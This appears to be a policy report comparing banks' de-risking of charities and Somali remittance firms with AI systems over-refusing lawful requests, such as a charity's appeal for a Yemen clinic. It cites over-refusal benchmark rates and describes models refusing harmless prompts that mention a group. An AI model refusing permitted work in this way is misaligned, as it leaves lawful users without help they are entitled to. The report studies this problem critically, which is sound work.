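# What bank de-risking of charities teaches about over-refusal in AI misuse policy

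## What do bank de-risking and AI over-refusal mean?

De-risking is when a bank ends or restricts service to a whole class of customers to avoid risk, instead of judging and managing each customer's risk. Over-refusal is when an AI system refuses a lawful, harmless request that its own policy allows. Charities, remittance companies and relief groups working in conflict zones have complained of de-risking for well over a decade. AI developers now have their own rules against helping terrorists raise money, and AI systems applying those rules could in principle turn away the same people.

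Suppose a small American charity wants to raise money for a clinic in a district of Yemen where an armed group on the US terrorist list holds some of the villages. It needs a bank to move the donations and an appeal letter in English and Arabic. It has no translator, so it asks an AI model to draft and translate the letter. The bank may decline to open an account, close the account later, or hold a transfer for weeks while a compliance officer asks about the clinic's suppliers. The model may decline to help with fundraising so close to an armed group, or it may give only general advice on writing appeals. The charity has broken no law, and neither the bank nor the developer has found any sign that it would.

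### The rules a bank works under

Counter-terrorist financing rules require banks to identify their customers, monitor accounts for suspicious activity and report it to the authorities. The industry groups them with anti-money laundering rules under the abbreviation AML/CFT. The World Bank's *De-risking impedes access to finance for non-profit organizations* observes that most people have encountered these rules as intrusive questions when opening an account.

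Sanctions lists are narrower and stricter. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) names particular people and organisations. According to OFAC, list-based sanctions either require the blocking (freezing) of all property of a listed party that comes into American hands, or forbid certain dealings with that party. According to the National Law Review, blocking also applies to any entity at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by blocked parties in total, and if a payment is unlawful but there is nothing to freeze, the bank must reject it.

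Material support is the US criminal offence of giving money, goods, services or certain other help to a designated terrorist organisation. The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* sets a maximum sentence of 20 years, or life if anyone dies as a result. The giver must know that the organisation is designated or that it engages in terrorism, but need not intend the gift to pay for violence. (A separate offence of terrorist financing does require the giver to intend the money for an attack, or to know that it will be used for one.) Congress justified the wider offence in 1996 with a finding that these organisations are so tainted by their criminal conduct that "any contribution to such an organization ...". It also replaced an exception for humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in violations with a narrower one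 for medicine and religious materials. Flour or tents given to a listed group are therefore not exempt, whatever the group does with them. A bank that becomes aware it holds funds in which a listed organisation has an interest must retain the funds and report them. If it knowingly fails to do so, it faces a civil penalty of $50,000 per violation or twice the sum involved, whichever is greater.

A humanitarian exemption allows specified aid work that sanctions or criminal law would otherwise prohibit. By 2023 the UN Security Council had adopted a global exemption for its sanctions, and the US Treasury had issued general licences for relief, peacebuilding and similar work, according to Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking*.

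The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for AML/CFT controls. The standard's central principle is the risk-based approach, under which controls should be proportionate to the assessed risk. A bank should identify its risky customers, check them more closely, and check the rest less closely. FATF (2014) added that this does not imply a "zero failure" approach, which matters to compliance officers concerned about the consequences of missing one bad payment. In 2025 FATF strengthened Recommendation 1 to stress proportionate controls and revised its method for assessing countries to match.

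### From the donor to the field office

A donor pays into the charity's account at an American bank. The charity then orders a transfer to its field office in Yemen, and its bank screens the names on the order. If that bank has no direct relationship with the bank in Yemen, it needs a correspondent bank, which carries payments for another bank, usually across borders, and can stop them itself. *What is Correspondent Banking?*, an explainer from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, gives the example of a customer in Morocco who holds euros and has to pay a supplier in dollars. The Moroccan bank will probably pay the supplier through a correspondent in the United States, which earns fees and commissions. The charity's money travels out of the United States in a similar way, sometimes through more than one correspondent, until a local bank credits the field office and the staff can pay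 for fuel and bandages.

Any bank on the route can delay or refuse the payment. The correspondent bank has usually had no dealings with the charity and knows it mainly from the payment message, where a country's name may be enough to cause a delay or refusal. IMPACT's *Executive summary and main findings of the research*, a study of how aid groups moved money for work in Syria, reports that for banks "any mention of Syria is a red flag". US sanctions guidance is less strict. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* states that, under set conditions, a bank is not expected to research people named in a wire who neither hold accounts with it nor appear on the sanctions list. The bank is still responsible for a payment if information it already had gave it reason to know that someone involved was subject to blocking.

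Getting money into the destination country can be the hardest part of a transfer. The CALP Network's *The impact of bank de-risking on the humanitarian response* describes how, during the Syrian war, the country's largest banks were under sanctions and little of the banking system remained outside government territory. Agencies therefore also had to work through Turkey, Lebanon and Jordan, whose own rules were difficult. A charity that banks have failed may turn to a money transfer operator, a company that sends remittances, but the operator needs its own bank account, and a bank can close that too. *How Illicit Finance Controls Can Make It Harder for Nonprofits* (Woodsome, 2018) reports that other charities have resorted to carrying cash. Displacement happens when excluded users, lawful or not, move to another channel, often one with less supervision. FATF gave it as a main reason for concern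 about de-risking, since investigators can trace money in a regulated bank far more easily than cash.

### De-risking and its neighbours

Official definitions of de-risking vary in breadth. FATF's 2014 definition covers ending or restricting relationships with "clients or categories of clients" to avoid risk rather than manage it. The US Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 is as broad and also includes failing to start a relationship. The Treasury's 2023 strategy, which that Act required, focuses on classes of customers. In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, Rosenberg (2023) described banks that cut off or restrict customers "indiscriminately with broad categories" instead of analysing the risk.

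Just Security objects that the Treasury's focus leaves out individual customers whom a bank drops after a superficial and arbitrary assessment. It also leaves out cases where nearly all banks decide, perhaps after careful thought, that they cannot manage the risk of the same customer. Both are fair complaints about policy, since a charity without an account is no better off for having been assessed individually. The narrow sense is still better for a comparison with AI because it picks out a particular error that can be looked for in both banks and machines, which is treating membership of a class as sufficient evidence about the member.

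Restriction includes delaying transfers. Woodsome says charities face delays more often than closed accounts, and that the delays can last weeks or months. A bank that holds one payment while it checks an unfamiliar name is managing risk as FATF asks, but it is de-risking if it holds or refuses payments because they are going to Yemen, regardless of who sends them.

Three other kinds of refusal can look the same to the charity. One is a justified closure. FATF expects a bank to end a relationship, case by case, where it cannot mitigate the risk. If the bank learned that the clinic's manager was passing a share of the donations to the armed group, and the charity would not replace the manager, closing the account would be sound practice.

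A sanctions block is a legal duty, regardless of the bank's appetite for risk. If the clinic belongs to a listed person, the bank must freeze the money, even if it trusts the charity, unless an exemption or licence applies.

A closure is politically motivated when the bank acts out of disapproval of the customer. The White House's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (August 2025) defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting service because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the provider disfavours for political reasons. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a refusal was political. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes a review of nine large banks in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, examined nearly 100,000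 complaints. In one case, PNC declined a credit line to a media company after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners. The regulator could not establish how widespread such conduct was, and not every case showed that politics had caused the refusal. It accepted that anti-money-laundering duties can justify turning a customer away, but warned that banks could also use compliance as a "pretext". Charities complain that banks often close accounts without giving reasons, so a Muslim relief group may never learn whether its bank feared a fine, disliked its cause or simply found the account unprofitable.

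Regulators and banks disagree about the motive even for plain de-risking. Regulators say banks misapply the risk-based approach and are driven as much by profit as by law, while banks blame unclear instructions about how much checking is enough. *Mitigating Financial Access Challenges*, by Kurtzer, Eckert and Ballard, records both positions.

### Over-refusal and its neighbours

AI developers set policies on how people may use their models and train the models to refuse what the policies forbid. Many add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block or reroute them. Over-refusal happens when the model or the classifier stops a request that is lawful, harmless and permitted by the policies.

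A refusal counts as over-refusal only if the developer's policy permits the request. Suppose a policy banned all help with fundraising for any district where a listed group operates. Refusing the Yemen charity would then follow the policy, so it would not be over-refusal, and the fault would lie in the policy. Such a blanket rule would also resemble de-risking more closely than a stray mistake by the model does. A developer can therefore have a low rate of over-refusal and still shut people out.

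A refusal is correct when the request is harmful. For example, a model should decline to write a letter that passes off a listed group's military funds as money for a clinic. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, calls the failure to refuse a harmful request "under-refusal".

Vague and partial answers are harder to classify. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how training produces false refusals, instructed its human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it appeared helpful but withheld the core of what the user had asked for. By that rule, the page of general advice on writing appeals is a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They grade what the reply delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree to the task and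 then don't do it. Of 3,200 replies from 16 models, 17% complied fully and 4% partially, and in another 2% an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request. All the prompts were harmful, so the figures don't show how often models fail honest users, but the same grades can be applied to honest requests. An English appeal without its Arabic translation is a partial answer, which a count of flat refusals would miss, just as a count of closed accounts misses transfers that arrive two months late.

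### Four outcomes

Leaving aside partial answers for now, every decision on a request falls into one of four categories. "Legitimate" here means lawful, harmless and within the developer's policy.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate request** | Over-refusal | Proper answer |
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal | Harmful compliance |

The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests (the upper row) that the system refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests (the lower row) that it complies with. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates for 21 models whose weights are public. It counted a harmless reply to a harmful request as safe, along with a refusal.

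The two rates had almost no correlation across the 21 models (r = −0.032), so models that were more cautious about bad requests showed almost no tendency to refuse more good ones. Four of the models had the following results on a set of prompts that probe this borderline.

| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
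| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata over-refused and was also unsafe, while Qwen did well on both measures. These are small models, well behind the current leading ones, and the percentages depend heavily on the prompts. *AOR-Bench*, which tested spoken requests that only seem harmful, found an average over-refusal rate of 66.20% for Gemini 2.5, a Google model since superseded. Neither result estimates how often a model would refuse a charity's request.

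The study by Al Hasan and Biswas also has a result that may be closer to de-risking. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who had only said they were proud to be Jewish. The mention of a group seems to have triggered the refusal, even though the prompt showed no harmful intent. These results don't show whether "Yemen" or "zakat" (the alms that Islam requires) has a similar effect in a fundraising request, but a matched-pair test could settle that for a given model. The test would send the model two requests that differ in one detail, such as the same clinic appeal for Yemen and for Peru, and compare the outcomes.

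This report examines whether AI developers' rules against terrorist fundraising and related misuse shut out the same lawful people whom banks have shut out and, if so, how to measure and limit the harm. The similarity between the two cases has to be demonstrated. A charity that loses its bank account may be unable to pay anyone, but a charity refused by a model can reword the request, try another model or find a translator. Banks face penalties set by statute, and it is not obvious that developers face comparable pressure. Governments, researchers and charities have documented bank de-risking for years, but there is little direct evidence on how AI systems handle charity work, and scores on general tests of over-refusal cannot substitute for it.

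## Which charities and relief efforts lost banking, and how often?

Most of the evidence on how often charities lose banking comes from asking the charities. Banks know whose accounts they closed and why, but they have little duty to publish this information. *Humanitarianism & the Exclusion of Muslim Charities from the Financial Sector* (Emon, 2026) recommended that Canada require its banks to report each year how many accounts they closed and why. Without such records, estimates depend heavily on which charities the researchers reached, and published closure rates range from 6% to 42%.

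### The American survey

The most reliable figures come from the United States. In February 2017 the Charity & Security Network, a resource centre for nonprofits, published a survey of US nonprofits that work abroad. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Hall, 2017) describes how researchers drew a random sample from 8,665 organisations identified in tax filings and telephoned their finance officers or executives. They completed 305 interviews, a response rate of 38%, with a margin of error of 5.4 percentage points. The Network campaigns on this subject, so it helps that George Mason University designed and ran the survey.

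Eckert (2018) told Congress in *International and Domestic Implications of De-Risking* that two-thirds of the nonprofits had trouble with banking, and that 15% had trouble constantly or regularly.

| Problem | Share of nonprofits |
|---|---|
| Delayed wire transfers | 37% |
| Higher fees | about 33% |
| Unusual requests for documents | 26% |
| Refusal to open an account | 10% |
| Closed account | 6% |

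Delays were about six times as common as account closures, and some lasted months. The nonprofits reported difficulties with transfers to every part of the world, not only to war zones.

The two-thirds figure counts nonprofits that had any difficulty with banks, including delays and higher fees, so the share that were de-risked in the strict sense must be smaller. A bank may raise its fees for reasons unrelated to terrorism, and some of the delays will have been sensible checks on particular payments.

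The closure rate is also uncertain. A margin of 5.4 points applies to shares near one half. For a share as low as 6%, the usual formula gives a margin of a little under 3 points, which puts the number of nonprofits with closed accounts between about 300 and 800 of the 8,665. That range accounts only for random sampling error, not for the 62% who did not take part. Their absence could have biased the result in either direction, because a charity with a grievance may be more willing to talk, while one that fears for its reputation may decline. A charity that folded after losing its only account could not have answered.

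Eckert also reports that when nonprofits cannot send money in time, about 42% resort to carrying cash and nearly 30% use money remitters. Some of those remitters were losing their own bank accounts.

### The British surveys

Britain has more surveys, but none is as well designed. In 2017 the Charity Finance Group (CFG), a membership body for people who manage charities' money, surveyed 34 NGOs. According to Civil Society News' *Most aid charities' bank accounts impacted by counter-terrorism regulations, finds report* (2018), four-fifths had had some problem with mainstream banking and a seventh (about five charities) had lost accounts. The share that lost accounts is more than double the American rate, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

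All 34 charities in the sample worked overseas and 88% had incomes above £1 million, according to the Charity & Security Network's summary, so the survey can't show how small charities fared. Its most useful figure may be that 41% had had a transfer delayed by a correspondent bank, which could happen even to a charity on excellent terms with its own bank.

*Humanitarian Action and Non-state Armed Groups* (Keatinge and Keen, 2017), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, drew on interviews and on a workshop and roundtable held with NGOs in autumn 2016. Keatinge and Keen did not try to count how many NGOs had lost banking, and they found NGOs reluctant to supply figures. Their examples show how a bank can restrict a customer without closing an account. One NGO received fewer than 75 compliance enquiries a year before 2014 and more than 600 in 2015. Another spent almost a year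 answering questions about a basic deposit account, which it did not intend to use for transfers, and never got the account. NGOs suspected that some banks hoped to wear them down until they went elsewhere, so that the banks would not have to refuse them.

Account closures may be rare, but a single one can be enough to force a charity to shut down. The same study describes a group that monitored human rights in Sudan and Somalia with money from the British Foreign Office. Its bank closed its only account, citing a "change in risk policy". The group lost access to more than £200,000 of its own money and could not pay its staff. The Foreign Office wrote a letter stressing the importance of the work, but no other bank would accept the group, and its auditor then left because the group had no bank account.

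CFG's *Charity Banking Challenges 2024* (2024) was a much larger survey, in which 1,907 people answered on behalf of their charities. Over the previous two years, 7% of the charities had had an account closed, and 12% had lost access to their funds, for example because the bank froze the account. The closure rate is similar to the American one, but this is probably a coincidence. The respondents chose to take part, nearly half came from youth groups such as Guide and Scout units, and 62% of the organisations had incomes under £10,000 a year. Many of their difficulties came from paperwork, above all changing who may sign for an account. Freezing an account because the treasurer missed a deadline for identity forms isn't de-risking, though the bank may be treating the charity badly.

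Only 79 of the respondents' organisations worked overseas. A quarter of the charities operating internationally had difficulty sending money abroad, as did three-quarters of those doing development work, though the second figure is based on only some of the 79. Two banks refused one respondent, who said they had hinted that work in Sierra Leone was "a problem".

The regulator's polling suggests that freezes affect a minority of ordinary charities. In a 2024 Charity Commission survey cited by ICAEW, the accountants' body, 6% of trustees reported frozen or blocked accounts in the past year, while 42% complained of poor service.

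CFG repeated its survey in 2026 and received 2,416 responses. CFG (2026) found fewer complaints about signatories (53%, down from 75%) and identity checks (143 charities, down from 254), and concluded that banks had begun to improve. But youth groups rose from 48% of respondents in 2024 to 69% in 2026, so part of the fall may be due to the change in who answered. CFG argues that the heavy presence of youth groups in every round does little harm to comparisons over time, but it doesn't address the size of the increase. It does accept, in *Banking admin takes up 12 million hours of charity time each year* (2026), that a voluntary survey may attract those who have had difficulties. The headline findings in 2026 concerned signatories, bank charges and branch closures, so they are of little use to a relief charity trying to pay a supplier in Syria.

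UK Finance, the banks' trade association, published its first report on charity banking in October 2026. According to Civil Society News' *Legislation and regulation can hamper charities’ banking access and use, report says* (2026), UK Finance acknowledged that the system does not work equally well for every kind of charity and that the rules can cause friction. It also maintained that banks generally apply a risk-based approach and that customers' feedback shows them "moving in the right direction". Its concession is about process and does not establish how many lawful charities banks have turned away.

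### Nineteen Muslim charities

The Muslim Charities Forum, a network of British Muslim charities, published a study in January 2025 with support from the University of Aberdeen. Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025) reports that 68% had difficulty opening accounts, 42% had lost banking services completely and 42% had serious trouble transferring funds. The study also found that relations with partners had suffered for 44%.

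Nineteen charities answered, so the percentages represent thirteen that struggled to open an account and eight that lost their banking. Even with a random sample of nineteen, the true share of Muslim charities that had lost banking could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. The Forum asked for volunteers instead. Charities with a bad experience had the most reason to volunteer, which would push the figures up. But most charities feared that any association with debanking would damage their reputation and cause more trouble with banks, which would have kept some of the worst cases away.

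The study establishes only that at least eight British Muslim charities had lost all banking services and that more had found it hard to get any. Others have tended to leave out the sample size when repeating the results. The Middle East Eye headline *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities* generalises from eight charities to the whole sector. The Muslim Charities Forum's *Strengthening Financial Inclusion Through Responsible Philanthropy* (2026) likewise states that 68% of Muslim charities struggle to open accounts.

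Four of the surveys compare as follows.

| Survey | Who answered | Lost an account | Trouble moving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2017 (Eckert) | 305 nonprofits working abroad, from a random sample | 6% | 37% had delays |
| CFG, reported 2018 (Civil Society News) | 34 NGOs working overseas, mostly with incomes over £1 million | about 14% | 41% delayed by a correspondent bank |
| CFG, 2024 (CFG) | 1,907 volunteers, mostly small domestic charities | 7% | 25% of those working internationally |
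| Muslim Charities Forum, 2025 (Newsio) | 19 volunteers, all Muslim charities | 42% | 42% |

These surveys cover different kinds of charity and did not all use the same question, so it would be a mistake to average them or read them as a trend. In all of them, charities had trouble moving money at least as often as they lost accounts. Only the American survey can support an estimate for a whole population of charities.

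### What happens after a bank holds a payment

Eckert's testimony describes the harm a delay can do, which percentages don't show. One nonprofit wanted to move $2 million from the United States to the United Kingdom to pay for a project to help Syrians through the winter. Neither country was one where an armed group could have taken the money, but the transfer was held for six months and then refused. By then the whole international organisation was short of cash, and its field office had not paid suppliers for what they had already delivered. Eckert reports that this broke the suppliers' trust and put the staff in danger.

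In another of Eckert's cases, a charity sent money through Turkey for a hospital in Aleppo. The payment took six months and cleared only after the siege had ended. In a second case, payments for fuel came so late that a hospital reportedly ran out, with severe complications for patients and suspected deaths. This account is uncertain because Eckert names neither the hospital nor the bank.

Keatinge and Keen describe an NGO's attempt to send cash to families fleeing the fighting around Mosul, in Iraq. The transfer was suspended because a word in the payment description partly matched the name of a town that Islamic State controlled. Clearing up the mistake took a month. The NGO's bank then cut ties with the bank used by the NGO's Iraqi partner, which delayed the payment by another month. The families got the money about eight weeks late and went without food and medicine in the meantime. The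 NGO had based its budget on a careful count of the people in need, but their number had since grown and the money now covered only some of them, which caused tension and security problems.

Two errors caused that delay. The first was a filter's false match, which staff could correct once they looked at the payment. The second was a decision about a whole bank, which the NGO could not have reversed by explaining its own project. An appeal process might shorten the first kind of delay but would do much less for the second.

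Late payment can also put aid workers at physical risk. In the Muslim Charities Forum study, a charity working in the Middle East said that after banks held up its payments, local vendors came to its field offices "demanding payment at gunpoint". Devex's headline for the same testimony, *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*, overstates it, since the people with guns were suppliers who wanted their money. Newsio reports that one charity in the study could not pay the doctors and nurses at its hospital in a conflict zone for two months, and that another, which supported Syrian refugee children with cancer in Turkey, waited a year for one payment.

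Nearly all these accounts come from charities speaking anonymously, and the banks' side is missing. A bank may have had a reason for a particular hold that it could not disclose. Still, several charities independently told researchers in two countries similar stories over a period of years, and the consequences they describe are what one would expect when an organisation with daily bills goes months without money. The cases establish that the harm happens, but not how often a delay leaves a nurse unpaid rather than only frustrating a finance director.

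Private crowdfunding appeals for Gaza ran into similar trouble. GoFundMe closed Gaza campaigns in 2024 and 2025, and responded to criticism by saying that its banks and payment partners require extra checks. If that is right, the platform was in much the same position as a charity's own bank when a correspondent bank objects. It may have been willing to carry the money, but it depended on other companies that could refuse. Campaign organizers deal only with the platform, so it is very hard for them to trace who was responsible.

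GoFundMe's reply explains why a payout might be slow, but it is a weaker explanation for a closure, unless the campaign failed the checks or nobody thought completing them was worth the cost. The complaints also can't be used to calculate a closure rate without the number of Gaza campaigns that stayed open, and judging whether that rate was unusual would require the rate for similar appeals elsewhere.

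### Who was hit hardest

The evidence is strongest for small charities. Eckert reports from the random sample that smaller nonprofits were more likely to face delayed transfers, higher fees and closed accounts. The finding on delays is better supported than the one on closures, because about 113 of the 305 nonprofits had delays and only about 19 had accounts closed, which is too few to compare large and small nonprofits reliably. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that small NGOs have fewer legal and finance staff to answer a bank's questions, as Keatinge and Keen point out.

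Large charities can lose banking too. HSBC cut ties with Islamic Relief Worldwide, one of the best-known Muslim aid charities, in 2015. Government funding may not offer much protection either. In Hall's figures, 11.3% of nonprofits with US government funding had lost accounts, against 4.8% of the rest. This is odd, since the government had presumably vetted the nonprofits it funded, but perhaps its grants tend to go to more dangerous places. However, the percentages amount to roughly eight of 71 funded nonprofits and eleven of 230 others, and with so few cases the difference may be due to chance.

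Claims that banks treat Muslim-led charities unequally are widespread, but measurement is poor. Keatinge and Keen judged from what NGOs told them that British Muslim humanitarian NGOs were "particularly affected". The Muslim Charities Forum blames Islamophobia, common names that match names on terrorist lists, cautious banks, work in places such as Syria, and the trouble that all charities have with banks' checks. UK Finance answered that banks restrict or close accounts only after careful consideration and solely to meet their regulatory obligations. The Charity Commission sided with the charities, at least on the quality of service, calling the findings "discouraging, but sadly not surprising" in Civil Society News' *Banks told to improve Islamophobia training as Muslim charities report access issues* (2025).

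The American survey cannot test the claim, because its "faith-based" category combines Muslim charities with Christian missions and Jewish relief agencies. Hall shows that faith-based and secular nonprofits lost accounts at the same rate, 6.3%. For the faith-based group, that is about six closures among some 95 nonprofits, and Muslim charities could have suffered most of them or none. CFG's sample is no better, because only about four of its 34 charities were Islamic.

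None of these surveys can separate the effect of a charity's religion from the effect of where it works. Muslim charities do a great deal of work in Syria, Yemen and other places that banks consider dangerous, so they could lose more accounts even if banks paid no attention to religion. They could also lose more because a compliance officer sees an Arabic name and rejects the charity without looking further. A proper test would compare Muslim and non-Muslim charities of similar size that send money to the same country. It is reasonable to believe that Muslim charities have had a harder time, because they and outside researchers consistently report it, but the size of the gap and how much religion contributes to it are unknown.

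Surveys may also understate the problem because some charities avoid work that could put their banking at risk. Emon found, from a literature review and consultations with charities and officials, that Muslim charities in Canada increasingly weigh their duty to respond to a disaster against the need to keep their banking. Some have withdrawn entirely from regions in great need. Keatinge and Keen heard the same in Britain, where NGOs were planning programmes around the places their banks would send money. A charity that gives up on Yemen to protect its account has no closure or delayed transfer to report in a survey.

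Even less is known about local groups in the countries that receive aid. The American and British surveys questioned charities in the United States and the United Kingdom, so neither sample included the Iraqi partner in the Mosul case, whose bank lost its link to the NGO's bank. Such a group may have no reserves and no second donor, so a two-month gap could hurt it more than it hurts the charity that sends the money. That is an inference from how aid works, and the survey results don't test it. The evidence on women-led groups is weaker still, because none of the surveys reports separate results for them. Those that are small or local presumably share the difficulties of other small and local groups, but the researchers did not ask whether banks treat them worse than similar groups led by men.

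## What happened when banks dropped Somali remittance companies?

When American and British banks dropped Somali remittance companies, some families waited weeks or months for money, and several companies began moving cash by courier. The collapse many people predicted did not happen. US agencies lacked the data to measure how much money failed to arrive. The closures also mattered to charities, because aid agencies in Somalia pay staff, partners and recipients through the same companies.

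### Why each company needed a bank

Somalia has had no proper banking system since its state collapsed in 1991, and the big international money transfer firms stayed away, so Somali-owned operators handled transfers instead. *Keeping the lifeline open* (Orozco and Yansura, 2013), a study for the aid groups Oxfam and Adeso, estimated that Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year. Humanitarian aid came to $861 million in 2012, an unusually generous year. Sending $200 from the United States cost about $10, or 5%, compared with a world average of 9%. Adeso used the operators to pay 20,887 households during the drought and famine of 2011.

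A taxi driver in Minneapolis who wants to send $200 to Mogadishu hands the cash to a local agent, who checks the sender's and recipient's names against the US sanctions list. The operator's clearinghouse, usually in Dubai, approves the transfer, and an agent in Mogadishu pays the recipient. The agents settle the debt between them later. According to the Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali Money Transfer Sector* (2014), agents abroad pool customers' deposits up to an agreed level, then pay them into the operator's national bank account.

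The bank then wires the money to Dubai. Hammond explains in *Somalia/money transfer* that Somali traders draw hard currency there to pay for imports and repay it inside Somalia in local currency. Because remittances coming into Somalia offset trade payments going out, little cash has to cross the border.

The bank therefore handles only the bulk payment, but an operator without a bank is left holding cash in Minneapolis while it still owes money in Dubai. In Britain, it could also lose its licence. Gibson (2014), writing for the Africa Research Institute, a London think tank, notes that operators handling more than €3 million a month needed authorisation from the financial regulator, and authorised firms had to have a bank account.

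### Sunrise, Barclays and Merchants

Most large American banks had stopped serving Somali remittance companies by the late 2000s, and most of the companies had moved to Sunrise Community Banks, a small Minneapolis bank. Sunrise closed their accounts in December 2011, after two prominent prosecutions of Somali-Americans in Minnesota. Most of the companies that Orozco and Yansura interviewed took several weeks to several months to find another bank and resume transfers. One taxi driver could not send money to his wife and children for more than a month. Some customers sent money through Kenya or the Middle East and paid two commissions, while others gave it to relatives or travellers to carry.

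Barclays was the next large bank to leave, telling money transfer companies in May 2013 that it would close their accounts. Colchester (2014) says about 250 companies were affected besides Dahabshiil, the largest Somali operator, but Gibson reports that Barclays planned to keep only 19 of its 165 money transfer clients, which would mean 146 closures. Most of the affected companies had nothing to do with Somalia. HSBC and other British banks had already largely withdrawn from the sector.

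Barclays gave two rather different explanations. In its letter to Dahabshiil, it stressed that the decision was "not a negative reflection of your Anti-Money Laundering standards" but a commercial one about the risks of the sector. In public, Barclays said that some money service businesses lacked proper checks and could be helping criminals without knowing it. It also feared large fines if criminals' payments passed through its accounts, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. The letter is close to a textbook statement of de-risking, since Barclays cleared the customer and dropped it because of its sector.

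The operators replied that nobody had documented a breach. The Rift Valley Institute's *Remittance transfers to Somalia* describes a September 2013 meeting in Nairobi where Dahabshiil's chief executive complained that Barclays would not say what the company could do to reduce the risk. According to Gibson, British regulators had never accused an authorised Somali operator of money laundering or terrorist financing.

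That reply answered the charge against particular companies well, but it did not remove the banks' worry. In 2013 an American jury convicted four Somali immigrants, one of whom had worked for an operator in San Diego, of conspiring to support a terrorist organisation, in a case involving $8,000. Orozco and Yansura also found that a tenth of the Somali-American operators admitted sometimes skipping identity checks for familiar customers or very small sums, and that US regulators often could not trace money beyond Dubai. An operator could tighten its identity checks, but it could do nothing about Somalia's lack of a central bank able to supervise payments.

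Even so, the American banks seem to have made little effort to tell careful operators from careless ones. Banks had sent one executive 40 letters closing or refusing accounts, without alleging wrongdoing in any of them. The Somali operators in the study had each lost an average of 19 accounts since the early 2000s, compared with 10 for five Latin American operators. Orozco and Yansura concluded that the banks were reacting to the destination of the money and found no evidence that they distrusted Somali-Americans as a community. Their samples were small, and the information on compliance came from the operators themselves. Still, at least one large bank thought individual review worth doing. After months of such review, U.S. Bank announced in April 2013 that it might have found a way to serve Dahabshiil.

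Barclays postponed its deadline several times under public pressure. Dahabshiil sued, arguing that Barclays was abusing a dominant position in the market for banking services to remittance companies. On 5 November 2013 the High Court granted an interim injunction that required Barclays to keep serving Dahabshiil until trial. According to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013), the judge found a serious issue to be tried on whether Barclays was dominant, and left for trial whether it had abused its position or had an objective justification.

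Barclays and Dahabshiil settled in April 2014, before the trial. Barclays agreed to a transition period in which Dahabshiil would end the relationship and find other arrangements. Dahabshiil had won almost a year's delay, but the settlement left no final ruling on whether a dominant bank may drop a whole class of customers to reduce its own risk.

In the United States, many operators had come to rely on Merchants Bank of California, which had one office and $94 million in assets. In June 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ordered the bank to improve its controls and to trace the source and destination of the money it wired. Merchants planned to close the Somali accounts that September, relented, and then closed them in February 2015. It told the operators that it could not meet the order "given the complexity of your business" (Los Angeles Times, *Money transfers cut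 off to Somalia*, 2015). The operators' representatives estimated that Merchants had handled about two-thirds of the more than $200 million transferred each year. The OCC responded that it had not restricted transfers to Somalia and wanted banks to judge customers case by case.

Merchants' own conduct had brought in the regulator. In 2017 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, fined the bank $7 million for wilful violations (FinCEN, 2017). Insiders at the bank owned or managed some of its money service clients, and they pushed staff to process those clients' payments without question, under threat of dismissal. FinCEN did not accuse the Somali operators, but they still lost their accounts at the bank.

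### The figures that circulated

Campaigners and officials often said that 40% of Somalis depended on remittances. A UN food security survey found a similar share, 42%, among just over 700 households in the northern regions of Puntland and Somaliland. Speakers at the Nairobi meeting sometimes named these regions and sometimes applied the figure to Somali families in general. By March 2015, the UK Government's *UK Somalia Remittance Factsheet* (2015) stated that 40% of all Somalis, or 3.4 million people, relied on remittances for basic needs, and credited the World Bank. It is unclear whether that number came from the northern survey. If it did, it may be too high for the whole country, since Bay and Bakool, in the south, had historically received less, according to Adeso's director at the meeting.

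Families depend on remittances to different degrees. Those in the northern survey spent the money on food, schooling and medical care, but also on starting small businesses and settling debts. A third of the recipients said they could not afford basic food without it.

The New Statesman (2013) reported that British Somalis sent home about £500 million a year, roughly $800 million at the time. That is about five times Orozco and Yansura's estimate of $162 million. They multiplied the number of people sending money by the average sum sent, $3,342 a year, using a migrant count from 2007 and a survey published in 2009.

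Their estimate is also shaky. They say they assume that 80% of migrants send money, but their table lists more senders in the United States (56,286) than the 2007 count has Somali migrants there (43,529). Applying the 80% consistently gives $136 million for Britain with the 2007 count, or $295 million with a World Bank count from 2010. Both are far below $800 million, which would have required all 110,326 Somali migrants in the World Bank's count for Britain, including children, to send more than $7,000 a year each. British-born Somalis may send money too, but probably not enough to close the gap.

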